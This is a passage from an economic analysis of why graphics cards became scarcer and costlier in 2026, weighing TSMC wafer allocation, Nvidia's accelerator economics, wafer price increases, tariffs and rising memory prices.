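Nvidia could also use an older process without redesigning a chip. It already has working designs for Samsung's 8nm process, so a reissued RTX 30 card would need no TSMC wafers. The card would still need memory, and it would suit people with smaller budgets but be too slow to replace an RTX 5080. TSMC's own spare capacity would not help. Wei said in July that demand for its mature processes was weak outside a few areas such as power-management chips and sensors, but the processes he gave as examples were 90nm and older, which are far too coarse for a modern graphics chip.

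### Would weaker AI spending free wafers?

Investors began to doubt the AI boom in the autumn of 2026. Deutscher (2026) reported in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* that TSMC's shares fell on 15 October despite strong results. 박 attributes the wider fall in Asian chip stocks to talk of slowing AI development, doubts about the returns on data centers, and worries about how companies would pay for them. In early December the main index of American chip shares dropped 6.4% on fears of weaker AI demand.

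TSMC's orders showed no such weakness. In October it forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3–54.3 billion, up from $46.7 billion in the third, and raised its 2026 growth forecast from just above 40% to about 44%. It said it had seen no sign of a slowdown, even after checking its customers' finances and the power supply for their data centers, and it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei was less definite about the longer run. According to 郑, he said customers were still raising their requests and he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

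This is good evidence about orders up to early 2027 but weaker evidence about what follows. Customers commit to wafers long before they sell the chips, so a downturn would show up late in TSMC's revenue. Su's December request is a useful check because it came from a buyer, after shares fell in October.

Orders could also fall a long way before any wafers became free. In July, analysts assumed that demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30–50% above supply. If that is right, demand would have to fall by 23–33% just to match what TSMC can make.

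Spare 3nm and 2nm wafers would not help buyers of current cards, which use TSMC's 4nm family. A fall in orders for Blackwell accelerators would help, because they use the same family. Nvidia would still owe TSMC for wafers it had committed to buy, and could use them for graphics chips where its contracts allowed. Those chips could reach shops in roughly six months, years before any from the July plants. TSMC might limit the gain by converting idle 4nm lines to 3nm more quickly. It could also postpone the Arizona plants, since Wei has tied their schedule to the market. A slump that made cards easier to find in 2027 could therefore leave less capacity for the cards of the early 2030s.

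## How scarce wafers are divided between AI chips and graphics cards

TSMC divides its wafers among companies such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD, and each company decides which of its chips to make with its share. The phrase "priority for AI" blurs these two decisions. If TSMC favored AI companies, Nvidia would receive more wafers, but Nvidia would still decide whether to use any of them for GeForce graphics chips.

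### TSMC's choice among customers

TSMC doesn't publish how much of each node's capacity each customer gets. In July, Wei talked about finding the right ratio among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. His remark is one of the few public descriptions of how TSMC divides capacity, and he was talking about AI chips.

In June he promised to keep prices stable. Even the rises of 5% to 10% that Uko reported are small for a company whose customers may want 30% to 50% more than it can make. If TSMC auctioned its wafers, they would go to whichever products earned the most, and graphics chips would be among the first to lose out. With stable prices, TSMC has to ration wafers some other way, and it seems to give a lot of weight to early commitments. By early 2025, customers had already taken all of the Arizona site's capacity through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *It will be a long time before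 we can meet customer demand*. AMD's Lisa Su was still asking for more wafers in December 2026, and presumably she would have paid for them.

Rationing by commitment gives some protection to a company that has already reserved wafers for graphics chips. It also favors companies that can promise to buy years ahead. Nvidia can make $390 billion of supply commitments only because of its AI sales, and a company that sold only graphics cards would be in a much weaker position. When TSMC divides wafers among its customers, Nvidia's AI business may therefore help its graphics cards by letting the company secure more wafers than it otherwise could.

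TSMC could still treat orders for graphics chips less favorably. Given Wei's caution about consumer products, the company may discount a forecast for gaming chips more heavily than one for accelerators. This is an inference, as Wei has not described turning down an order because it was for graphics cards.

### What a wafer earns

For Nvidia, the cost of making graphics chips includes whatever it could have earned by using the same wafers for something else, which economists call the opportunity cost. To estimate it, start with the number of dies that fit on a wafer. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is:

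dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The number of dies that fit on a wafer is roughly the wafer's area divided by the die's area, minus the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 153 of the 378 mm² dies in the RTX 5080, or 70 of the 750 mm² dies in the RTX 5090. It holds about 65 dies of 800 mm², roughly the size Nvidia uses in its accelerators. Each accelerator needs two dies, so a wafer holds enough for at most 32 accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators are the fair comparison because they use the same 4nm process family as the cards.

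Nvidia doesn't publish a price for its accelerators, but figures from its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) imply about $71,000 per GPU. Colette Kress, the finance chief, told analysts in August that Nvidia could earn about $25 billion for each gigawatt of data center capacity equipped with Blackwell, and that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site could hold about 1.5 million GPUs.

That sum includes networking equipment and other parts of the system. Networking accounted for $15 billion, or a fifth, of the data center division's $75 billion in revenue in the quarter to April, according to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Subtracting a fifth leaves about $57,000, which still includes the memory and the accompanying CPUs.

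PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI* gives a shop price of over $4,000 for the RTX 5090 around the time of the May results. The table uses $4,000 for that card and assumes a round $1,000 for the RTX 5080. It shows sales per wafer if Nvidia can use every die and if it can use only flawless ones, assuming, as before, one fatal defect per 10 cm².

| | RTX 5080 | RTX 5090 | Blackwell accelerator |
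|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 153 | 70 | 65 |
| Sales per unit | $1,000 (assumed) | $4,000 | $57,000 |
| Units per wafer, every die usable | 153 | 70 | 32 |
| Sales per wafer, every die usable | $153,000 | $280,000 | $1.8 million |
| Units per wafer, flawless dies only | 105 | 33 | 14 |
| Sales per wafer, flawless dies only | $105,000 | $132,000 | $0.8 million |

The true yields lie between the two cases, since Nvidia can sell many imperfect dies. In either case, a wafer of accelerators brings in roughly 6 to 12 times as much as a wafer of graphics chips. This comparison overstates Nvidia's revenue from graphics cards, because it counts the full retail price and Nvidia receives only part of that.

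Accelerators also cost much more to build, so comparing sales could exaggerate the difference in profit. But *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reported that Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter to October. Data centers accounted for 93% of revenue, so their margin must have been at least 73%, even if everything else Nvidia sold had cost nothing to make. At that margin, a fully usable wafer of accelerators would earn a gross profit of about $1.3 million, more than four times the retail sales from a wafer of RTX 5090s. The wafer's price makes little difference, since Nvidia pays it either way.

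Nvidia still makes graphics cards, although this reasoning implies it should have stopped. Its gaming revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. At $280,000 a wafer, that represents about 15,000 wafers. Data center revenue in the same quarter was $51.2 billion, or about 23,000 wafers at the full $71,000 per GPU. Gaming may therefore have used about 40% of these wafers while bringing in less than 8% of Nvidia's revenue. The estimate is rough, partly because gaming revenue includes chips for consoles, but the 15,000 wafers could in principle have made almost half a million accelerators worth some $35 billion.

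Nvidia may have strategic reasons to keep selling the cards, but a simpler explanation is that it couldn't have turned all those wafers into finished accelerators. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, told analysts in August that nearly all open AI models run on Nvidia hardware because it is so widespread, and he included PCs in that. Still, $30 billion a quarter is a lot to give up for a foothold in PCs.

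### Packaging and memory as separate limits

Nvidia can build only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows, whether that is GPU dies, CoWoS packaging or HBM. If it has dies waiting for packaging, another 4nm wafer does not increase its accelerator output, and the opportunity cost of using that wafer for graphics chips falls close to zero. The $1.8 million in the table applies only when wafers are the scarcest input.

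Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between the summer of 2026 and the middle of 2028, Kress said in August. If all of them are Rubins, at 32 per wafer, their dies would take about 63,000 wafers. TSMC's 3nm lines can process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, according to Taiwan's Commercial Times, cited in *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). The whole order would occupy those lines for less than two weeks, or nearly four weeks if Nvidia could use only flawless dies.

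Packaging would take longer. A Rubin package covers about four times the reticle limit, or around 3,400 mm², so about nine fit on a packaging wafer. The order would need about 220,000 packaging wafers, which is nearly two months' work at the 125,000 a month that Zeng gave as TSMC's target. This supports Tom's Hardware's view that packaging limits accelerator production more than wafer supply does. The comparison understates total demand for 3nm wafers because it leaves out phone chips and processors, which also need those wafers but mostly don't need CoWoS.

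Memory could also be the limit. In August Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said Nvidia was working with all three major suppliers to increase capacity. A shortage would raise prices, but she was speaking of memory in general, and high prices don't prove that Nvidia lacks HBM. When an analyst asked which constraint was holding back Nvidia's growth, Huang didn't pick one, but talked about demand, the supply chain, and the two or three years it can take to secure land and power for a data center. Later in the call he said only that Nvidia had secured a lot of supply and needed much more.

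The objection is weaker for products that benefit from AI demand but use neither CoWoS nor HBM, because a shortage of either doesn't stop wafers from going to them. Nvidia's workstation cards are the clearest example, since they use the same dies as GeForce cards, with more GDDR memory. Businesses buy them for design work and for running AI models, at much higher prices than gamers pay. Even if Nvidia can't make accelerators in place of RTX 5090 dies, it can still put those dies into workstation cards.

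A company with spare wafers could also make more server CPUs if it has a design for the node. Most server CPUs don't need HBM. Kress said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, are increasing demand for them, and she expected Nvidia's CPU revenue to more than double in the following fiscal year.

### Did the 4nm lines have room in 2026?

TrendForce found TSMC's 5/4nm lines full in the second quarter of 2026, and TSMC's revenue from them barely fell in the third. If shortages of packaging and memory had limited accelerator production enough to leave spare wafers, TSMC's 4nm lines should have had room for other chips.

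Full production lines show only that customers had uses for the wafers, not that every possible accelerator was being built, and some of those wafers became graphics chips. Still, a designer that wanted extra 4nm wafers in mid-2026 would have had to take them from someone else, so premise 3, that graphics cards need the same capacity as AI chips, holds for that period.

Nvidia's move to Rubin could change this. Rubin shipments began in August, so the $89.0 billion of data center revenue in the quarter to July came from Blackwell and other products. In the next quarter, data center revenue excluding Rubin was about $87.6 billion, so sales of Nvidia's older data center products had leveled off after several quarters of rapid growth.

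Nvidia had started making the chips behind those sales months earlier, so its Blackwell wafer orders may have begun to fall by late 2026. They may also have held steady, since Nvidia can't meet all the demand for its chips, and a customer that can't get a Rubin may well take a Blackwell instead. In August Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, which runs to January 2028, although customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100%. Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least then. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she raised the forecast to 75% in November.

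If Blackwell production falls in 2027, graphics chips could use the freed 4nm wafers without changing node. They would compete for those wafers with AMD's processors and other companies' 4nm chips, and TSMC's plan to convert some of the lines to 3nm would reduce the supply. 4nm could plausibly become less crowded, but the figures up to October don't yet show it.

Graphics cards are in a worse position at 3nm. Sohail reports that TSMC couldn't meet AI demand for 3nm wafers even after raising output to as much as 175,000 a month. The opportunity cost of using a wafer for graphics cards is also higher. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt with Vera Rubin, the full system built around the Rubin GPU. By the same method as before, that is about $113,000 per GPU, including networking, or $3.6 million per wafer. A future GeForce card made at 3nm would use a better process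 but compete directly with Rubin for wafers.

### Nvidia's sales and supply statements

Nvidia's accounts became less useful for tracking graphics cards in May 2026, when the company replaced its old revenue breakdown with two main categories, data center and Edge Computing. Edge Computing combines gaming with workstations, cars, robotics and some telecoms equipment. As Tom's Hardware noted, graphics sales no longer appear separately.

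Nvidia restated its revenue for the previous two years to allow comparisons. The table combines those figures with its later results, which Nvidia published in August and secwatch.observer summarized in November. The shares are calculated from these figures.

| Quarter ending | Data center | Edge Computing | Edge Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 10.2% |
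| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 8.5% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $8.2 billion | 7.1% |

Nvidia's Edge Computing revenue grew by 42% over the year, but its share of total revenue fell because data center sales more than doubled. The share had been 13.4% in the quarter to April 2024. It would have fallen even if Nvidia had sold more graphics cards each quarter, so the fall does not prove that Nvidia is abandoning gamers, as is sometimes claimed.

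The growth in Edge Computing revenue doesn't show that Nvidia sold more gaming cards. Gaming's $4.3 billion made up about three-quarters of the category in the quarter to October 2025. If gaming revenue had stayed at that level, the rest of the category would have had to grow from $1.5 billion to $3.9 billion to produce the latest total. That would be a steep rise, but Nvidia attributed the growth mainly to workstations. In May, Kress said workstation demand was robust while consumer demand "fell modestly due to higher memory and system prices". Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics market, also reported strong workstation sales in the next quarter and said high memory and system prices were holding back demand for consumer PCs.

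This explanation differs from the one in premise 2. Kress described buyers who were put off by prices, not a company that had moved its wafers to more valuable chips. She had reason to prefer her version, since customers are more likely to forgive expensive memory than a decision to neglect them. Both explanations can be true. If Nvidia sent fewer dies to its board partners, cards would become scarcer and more expensive, and some buyers would give up, which Nvidia might report as weak demand.

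Kress didn't mention gaming in her prepared remarks in August, and most of what she said about supply concerned AI systems. That is understandable on an investor call, given the revenue at stake, but it leaves the second level of allocation, Nvidia's division of wafers among its own products, largely undocumented. Nvidia has a strong financial reason to favor accelerators and workstation cards whenever they compete with GeForce for the same wafers. It has not published how many wafers each product gets, so nobody outside the company can measure how far it has done so.

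### AMD's promise of more supply in 2027

In October, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the company had expanded its supply during 2026 and would "substantially increase our supply in 2027". She was talking about AI chips for data centers, according to TechRadar's *AMD CEO vows to 'substantially increase' chip supply in 2027*, which took the quotation from Yahoo Finance. She made no such promise for Radeon graphics cards or Ryzen PC processors.

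TechRadar considers Su's statement bad news for Radeon buyers, if anything, because it underlines AMD's commitment to AI, but that goes further than what Su said. More accelerators need not mean fewer Radeon cards, since the two don't always use the same wafers. The compute dies in AMD's MI350 accelerators are made at 3nm, while its RX 9000 graphics chips are made at 4nm. AMD's CPUs compete more directly with Radeon cards for 4nm wafers, and AMD can use wafers for CPUs without waiting for CoWoS capacity.

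Su's request to Wei two months later also suggests that AMD had not secured everything it wanted for 2027. If TSMC finds more wafers for AMD, they will probably go first to the data center chips Su has already promised.

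## What TSMC's price increases add to the cost of a card

Premise 4 is that scarcity and higher wafer costs both raise the price of a card. The effect of wafer costs is easier to check. Even the largest TSMC price increase reported in the press would add only about $50 to the cost of making an RTX 5080. The buyer could pay several times that amount extra if Nvidia, the board partner and the shop each add a percentage margin, or nothing extra if a shortage already sets the price.

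### The reported increases

In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) reported analysts' forecasts that TSMC's advanced nodes would cost 3% to 10% more in 2026. In May 2026, Taiwan's Commercial Times expected 3nm prices to rise by up to 15% in the second half of the year and perhaps another 5% to 10% in 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026). Today's graphics cards contain no 3nm chips, so the 15% increase would affect accelerators such as Rubin and possibly the next generation of cards.

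In June, Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported that the increases extended to every node from 7nm down, which includes the 4nm family. Customers gave conflicting figures, mostly between 5% and 10%, and some increases had already begun. On 21 July, Nikkei Asia reported the same range but said the increases would start at the beginning of 2027. It also described a surcharge of 10% to 15% on high-performance computing orders above the volume a customer had originally committed to, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026). The 25% in the headline of Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) is the sum of the two maximums, 10% and 15%.

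TSMC has confirmed none of these figures. Kalia and Shah reported that a spokesperson told Reuters the company doesn't comment on pricing and that its strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic". Culpium received the same reply and took it as a tacit admission. Bank forecasts fall in the same range. J.P. Morgan expects 8% to 10% on advanced nodes in 2027, and Nomura expects 5% to 10% on 2nm, 3nm and 5nm, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Advises IC Designers of Mature-Node Price Hikes Effective Jan. 2027* (2026). The banks and newspapers may well be talking to the same customers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But a modest increase also fits the estimates in S&P Global (2026), where analysts attribute TSMC's expected growth mainly to more wafers and fuller fabs, not higher prices.

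Wei's fuller answer to shareholders is consistent with these increases, despite his June assurance of stable prices. Lee reported for Reuters that, when asked whether TSMC could raise prices, Wei said "I'd like to do that", but added that he didn't want to do it suddenly, as memory companies had. *TSMC does not rule out price rises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wendell Huang, the finance chief, also left room for increases when he spoke to the BBC, but ruled out sudden fourfold or fivefold ones. An increase of 5% to 10%, with about six months' notice, is compatible with both statements.

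More recent reports give higher numbers. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) said in November that Taiwanese chip designers had begun receiving notices of 2027 price increases of 10% to more than 20%. These covered other foundries as well as TSMC, and TrendForce expects the steepest increases on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, but graphics chips use 12-inch wafers. For a 4nm wafer, 10% is still a reasonable working figure and 25% a pessimistic one.

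### From the wafer to the die

TSMC keeps its wafer prices secret, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Culpium estimates that about 15% of TSMC's revenue comes from things other than wafers, which leaves $34 billion of wafer sales in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC attributed 30% of wafer revenue to 3nm, or about $10.3 billion. Its 3nm lines could process about 130,000 wafers a month early in the year and 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter. Because a wafer takes three months or more to make, some of those sold in the second quarter were started when capacity was lower, so TSMC probably sold between 390,000 and 525,000 3nm wafers that quarter. That implies a price of $20,000 to $26,000 each. A 4nm wafer should cost less because the process is older, so the example below assumes $20,000.

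A wafer holds about 153 RTX 5080 dies, of which about 105 would be flawless at the defect rate assumed earlier. Each die therefore costs Nvidia between $131, if it can sell all of them, and $190, if it can sell only the flawless ones.

| Wafer price increase | Extra cost per die, every die usable | Extra cost per die, flawless dies only | Share of a $1,000 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7 | $10 | 0.7–1.0% |
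| 10% | $13 | $19 | 1.3–1.9% |
| 25% | $33 | $48 | 3.3–4.8% |

The RTX 5090's much larger die costs $286 to $606 on the same assumptions. A 10% TSMC price increase adds $29 to $61, at most 1.5% of the price of a $4,000 card. If a 4nm wafer cost $26,000, all these amounts would be 30% higher, but the added cost would still be small compared with the price of the card. Packaging and testing companies have also raised their prices, but routine packaging is a minor cost for a graphics chip.

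The 25% row probably overstates what Nvidia will pay on average. In *AI demand pushes hardware prices higher*, Peddie argues that Nvidia's effective increase could exceed 20% because it habitually orders more than it forecast, while AMD's would stay closer to the base rate. But the surcharge applies only to the excess. With a base increase of 10% and a surcharge of 15%, the average passes 20% only if more than two-thirds of Nvidia's wafers are above its commitments. That is unlikely, because Nvidia has $390 billion of supply commitments. If a fifth of its wafers carried the surcharge, the average increase would be 13%.

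The surcharge matters more to a designer that wants extra graphics chips during a shortage, because it raises the price of the extra wafers. TSMC counts GPUs as high-performance computing in its accounts, so the surcharge may well apply to gaming chips. Even then, an extra $33 to $48 per die is unlikely to stop Nvidia from making a $1,000 card. The money it could earn by making accelerators instead is a far greater deterrent.

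The increases would add more to the cost of a future card on 3nm. If TSMC raised 3nm prices by 15% in late 2026 and another 10% in 2027, they would rise 26.5% in total. A flawless die the size of the RTX 5080's would then cost $50 to $66 more than at the second-quarter price, on top of whatever the move from 4nm to 3nm had already added.

### Percentage margins along the supply chain

The extra $19 from a 10% wafer increase can grow on its way to the shop. Many companies set prices to protect their gross margin. A company that wants a margin m charges its cost divided by (1 − m), so an extra dollar of cost raises its price by more than a dollar. With three companies in a row, the formula is:

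extra retail price = extra die cost ÷ [(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)(1 − m₃)]

Here m₁ is the chip designer's margin, m₂ the board partner's, and m₃ the combined margin of the distributor and shop. Nvidia doesn't publish its margin on graphics chips, so the table uses both 50% and roughly 75% for m₁. The second figure is Nvidia's margin across all its products. The table also uses the higher die cost and an assumed 10% for each of m₂ and m₃.

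| Wafer price increase | Everyone passes on the dollar cost only | Designer keeps a 50% margin | Designer keeps a 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 | $24 | $47 |
| 10% | $19 | $47 | $94 |
| 25% | $48 | $118 | $235 |

How the companies between TSMC and the buyer set their prices therefore matters more than whether TSMC raises its prices by 5% or 10%. In the bottom row of the last column, which is an extreme case, the retail price rises by more than the die originally cost.

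Nvidia could also absorb the increase with little trouble. TrendForce cites a CNBC report of estimates that Nvidia would account for about $33 billion of TSMC's revenue in 2026, so a 10% increase would cost it about $3.3 billion. Nvidia's revenue in the four quarters to October was about $362 billion, so absorbing the full increase would lower its gross margin by about one percentage point. TechSpot reports that Taiwanese chip designers would lose four to five points if they couldn't pass on their increases.

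Board partners have less room to absorb a price increase. AMD sells them graphics chips and memory together at a single price, so they may not be able to tell how much of an increase comes from wafers. PC Gamer's *TSMC admits it's 'jealous' of memory chipmakers' margins* mentioned a July report that AMD might raise that price.

### How much of the increase reaches the buyer

A company that can afford to absorb a cost increase may still pass it on to buyers. Economists call the share of the increase that reaches the buyer the pass-through. If the die costs $19 more and the card's price rises by $19, pass-through is one.

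Where many sellers compete and prices are already close to cost, sellers pass on nearly all of a cost increase because they have little profit to give up. A monopolist may pass on less. Suppose it can sell Q cards at a price of P = a − bQ, and each card costs c to make. Its most profitable price is (a + c)/2, so an extra dollar of cost raises the price by 50 cents, because passing on the full dollar would lose too many buyers. With two equal competitors that each decide how many cards to make, the price rises by 67 cents.

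Nvidia and AMD are the only two large chip designers in the graphics card market, although they are far from equal. Both buy 4nm wafers from TSMC, so when TSMC charges more, it is easier for each to raise prices. If only AMD's costs went up, it would risk losing buyers to Nvidia by raising its prices.

Pass-through can exceed one if the buyers who remain at high prices are not very sensitive to them. Suppose a 1% price rise loses 3% of sales, however high the price already is. A monopolist then maximizes its profit by charging 1.5 times its cost, so each extra dollar of cost adds $1.50 to the price. In this case, a company that keeps a fixed percentage margin out of habit is also choosing the most profitable policy. People who buy a $4,000 card probably respond to prices more like this than people looking for the cheapest card that will run a game.

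A widely reported price increase may also help sellers by giving them all a reason to raise prices at the same time, with less fear that a rival will keep its prices down. Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, describes discussion of whether Intel and other chip companies would gain this freedom to raise prices.

Many gamers already own a working card and can wait to buy a new one, which limits how much of TSMC's increases sellers can pass on, especially on cheaper models. TechSpot reports that low-end chips are the hardest to raise prices on, and that some Taiwanese designers are prepared to drop products and use the wafers for more valuable ones. If Nvidia or AMD did this with graphics cards, buyers would find fewer cheap models, and the average price they paid would rise even if no individual card became more expensive.

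These calculations assume that designers can make as many chips as they want to sell, which isn't true in a shortage. The number of cards is then fixed for some months, and the price rises until only that many people are still willing to buy. A higher wafer price reduces the profit of Nvidia or its board partners but doesn't change the shop price. The worse the shortage, the less the wafer cost matters to the buyer, whereas Premise 4 treats scarcity and wafer costs as pressures that add up.

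TSMC's January 2027 increase doesn't add to the cost of any card sold in 2026, though people might push prices up early by hurrying to buy before it reaches cards. TechSpot expects the 2027 prices to affect chip shipments around March or April. Peddie expects consumers to notice in the middle or later part of 2027, because products already in production use wafers bought under old contracts, and board partners and shops have their own stock to sell. The smaller increase forecast for 2026 could have reached cards by the second half of the year. At its upper limit of 10%, it would account for $12 to $17 of the present cost of an RTX 5080 die.

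### The cost of building in Arizona

Nikkei's sources cited overseas plants as one reason for the increases. Huang told CNBC that building a fab in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. The difference in wafer cost is smaller, because much of a fab's cost is machinery, which TSMC buys from the same suppliers wherever it builds. AMD's Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more. That would add $7 to $38 to the cost of an RTX 5080 die.

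This premium would add directly to the cost of a graphics card only if the card's chip came from Arizona, and the site's reported products don't include chips for graphics cards. TSMC could still spread the cost over all its customers. In October Wei said that the price of a wafer depended on the technology and on where TSMC made it, according to SETN's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, a Taiwanese report on the analysts' call. This suggests that customers who want American wafers pay more for them. J.P. Morgan expects TSMC to raise its advanced-node prices generally to protect its margins from the cost of expanding abroad. TSMC may be combining a general increase with a higher price for American wafers.

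TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. In October 2025 it had put that year's effect at one to two points, according to Taiwan News. A three-point loss from the 67.7% margin of the second quarter of 2026 would raise costs from $32.30 to $35.30 per $100 of sales. TSMC could recover the lost dollars by raising prices 3%, but restoring the 67.7% margin would take an increase of about 9%. Overseas costs could therefore explain a small part of the reported price increases or nearly all of them, depending on whether TSMC aims to recover the dollars or the percentage.

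However, TSMC had little need to raise prices. Its gross margin rose roughly eight points in nine months, from about 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025, even though its first Arizona fab was already running. The margin slipped in the third quarter of 2026, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of 2nm chips.

Market power is at least as good an explanation. Culpium's sources say TSMC's senior managers have been telling sales staff since early 2026 to find ways to charge more, after watching memory makers raise prices. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain heard the October call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly.

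Higher prices help pay for new fabs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* estimated that an earlier round of increases would bring in $9 billion, over a fifth of TSMC's 2025 capital spending but not enough to build a 2nm fab. Someone who buys a card in 2027 may therefore contribute a few dollars to fabs that are unlikely to make chips before 2030.

### Tariffs on chips and cards

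For American buyers, a tariff on finished cards could cost more than TSMC's increases. Importers pay a tariff on the value of the whole card, including its memory, cooler and circuit board. A 15% duty on a card imported at $800 would be $120, about six times the extra die cost from a 10% wafer increase. The tariff would still apply to a card with a graphics die made in Arizona if the die was packaged and the card assembled in Asia before being imported.

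In January 2026 the US government put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. It exempted chips for American data centers and for consumer products, so the tariff did not cover gaming cards. The government said at the time that it might extend the tariff to a broader range of semiconductors.

The 15% rate in the January trade deal applied to Taiwanese goods in general, and the US government had exempted many computer parts from its country-by-country tariffs since April 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind those tariffs did not authorize them, though the government can impose tariffs under other laws. Cards assembled in China can face separate duties. The rate on a card therefore depends on its customs category, its country of assembly and the date. Buyers outside the United States don't pay American import duties, but TSMC's wafer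 prices affect the cost of their cards too.

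## Memory prices as a competing explanation

Higher memory prices probably added $80 to $130 to the cost of building an RTX 5080 between early 2025 and July 2026, several times what any TSMC price increase could have added by then. AI demand is still the main cause, but it raised the cost of the card by raising the price of memory, which comes from the fabs of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, not TSMC.

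### How AI demand makes graphics memory scarce

The production lines that make HBM and GDDR can also make DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs. HBM became so profitable that memory makers moved lines to it, which reduced the supply of ordinary DRAM and raised its price, as S&P Global (2026) explained in January. A gigabyte of HBM takes more wafer area than a gigabyte of DDR5, so the makers gave up more gigabytes of ordinary memory than they gained in HBM.

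Higher prices then made ordinary DRAM attractive to manufacturers again. HBM3E, the kind of HBM on Blackwell accelerators, used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. TrendForce expected it to cost only one to two times as much by the end of 2026, and some makers were already shifting capacity to DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. TrendForce also estimates that some kinds of DDR5 earn more per wafer than HBM, according to Zafar's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. Data centers need both because AI agents run largely on servers with ordinary CPUs and DDR5. Graphics memory therefore loses capacity to server memory as well as to HBM.

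Memory makers can easily shift capacity from GDDR to DDR5 because the two use similar manufacturing processes. TrendForce gave this as the reason graphics memory prices would keep rising in early 2026 despite softer demand, in a forecast reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC. *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), from TrendForce's memory price service DRAMeXchange, describes a summer of weak laptop sales and disappointing GDDR7 demand from the RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia workstation card. GDDR prices rose anyway, which is good evidence of a squeeze on supply, because memory makers had moved capacity to other products.

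By June the shortage had spread from HBM to almost every type of memory, according to *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe because TrendForce expects total spending to grow by 50%, which would leave about 9% less than in 2026 for everything else. Nvidia expects its own revenue to grow by about 75% in the same period. But even at 47%, gamers are competing for memory against a very large amount of spending.

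Contracts also favor data centers. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) argue in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that the three makers have diverted memory from consumers by signing larger and longer agreements with fewer customers. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to such agreements, according to Kwon (2026) in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, a Korean report on the memory market.

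### Contract prices from 2025 to 2027

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with the memory makers, usually every quarter. TrendForce's public summaries describe GDDR6 and GDDR7 prices as rising along with those of other DRAM, but their percentages are for conventional DRAM as a whole, which excludes HBM. For the first half of 2026, the table uses reported increases by Samsung alone, from an article linked in Saleem's *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year* (2026). The October 2025 figure comes from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), and the figures from late 2026 onward come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

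| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +18–23% | conventional DRAM, forecast | TrendForce |
| Q1 2026 | +90% | Samsung's phone and commodity DRAM | Saleem |
| Q2 2026 | +50–60% | Samsung's phone and commodity DRAM | Saleem |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | conventional DRAM, forecast | DRAMeXchange |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | general-purpose DRAM, forecast | EconoTimes |
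| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | general-purpose DRAM, forecast | EconoTimes |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | general-purpose DRAM, forecast | EconoTimes |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0–5% each | general-purpose DRAM, forecast | EconoTimes |

The increases up to the third quarter of 2026 compound to roughly a fourfold rise. Peddie put the rise at fivefold over the year to August. Retail prices rose by a similar amount. Burke and colleagues found that 32 GB DDR5 kits cost 363% more in September 2026 than a year earlier, or about 4.6 times as much.

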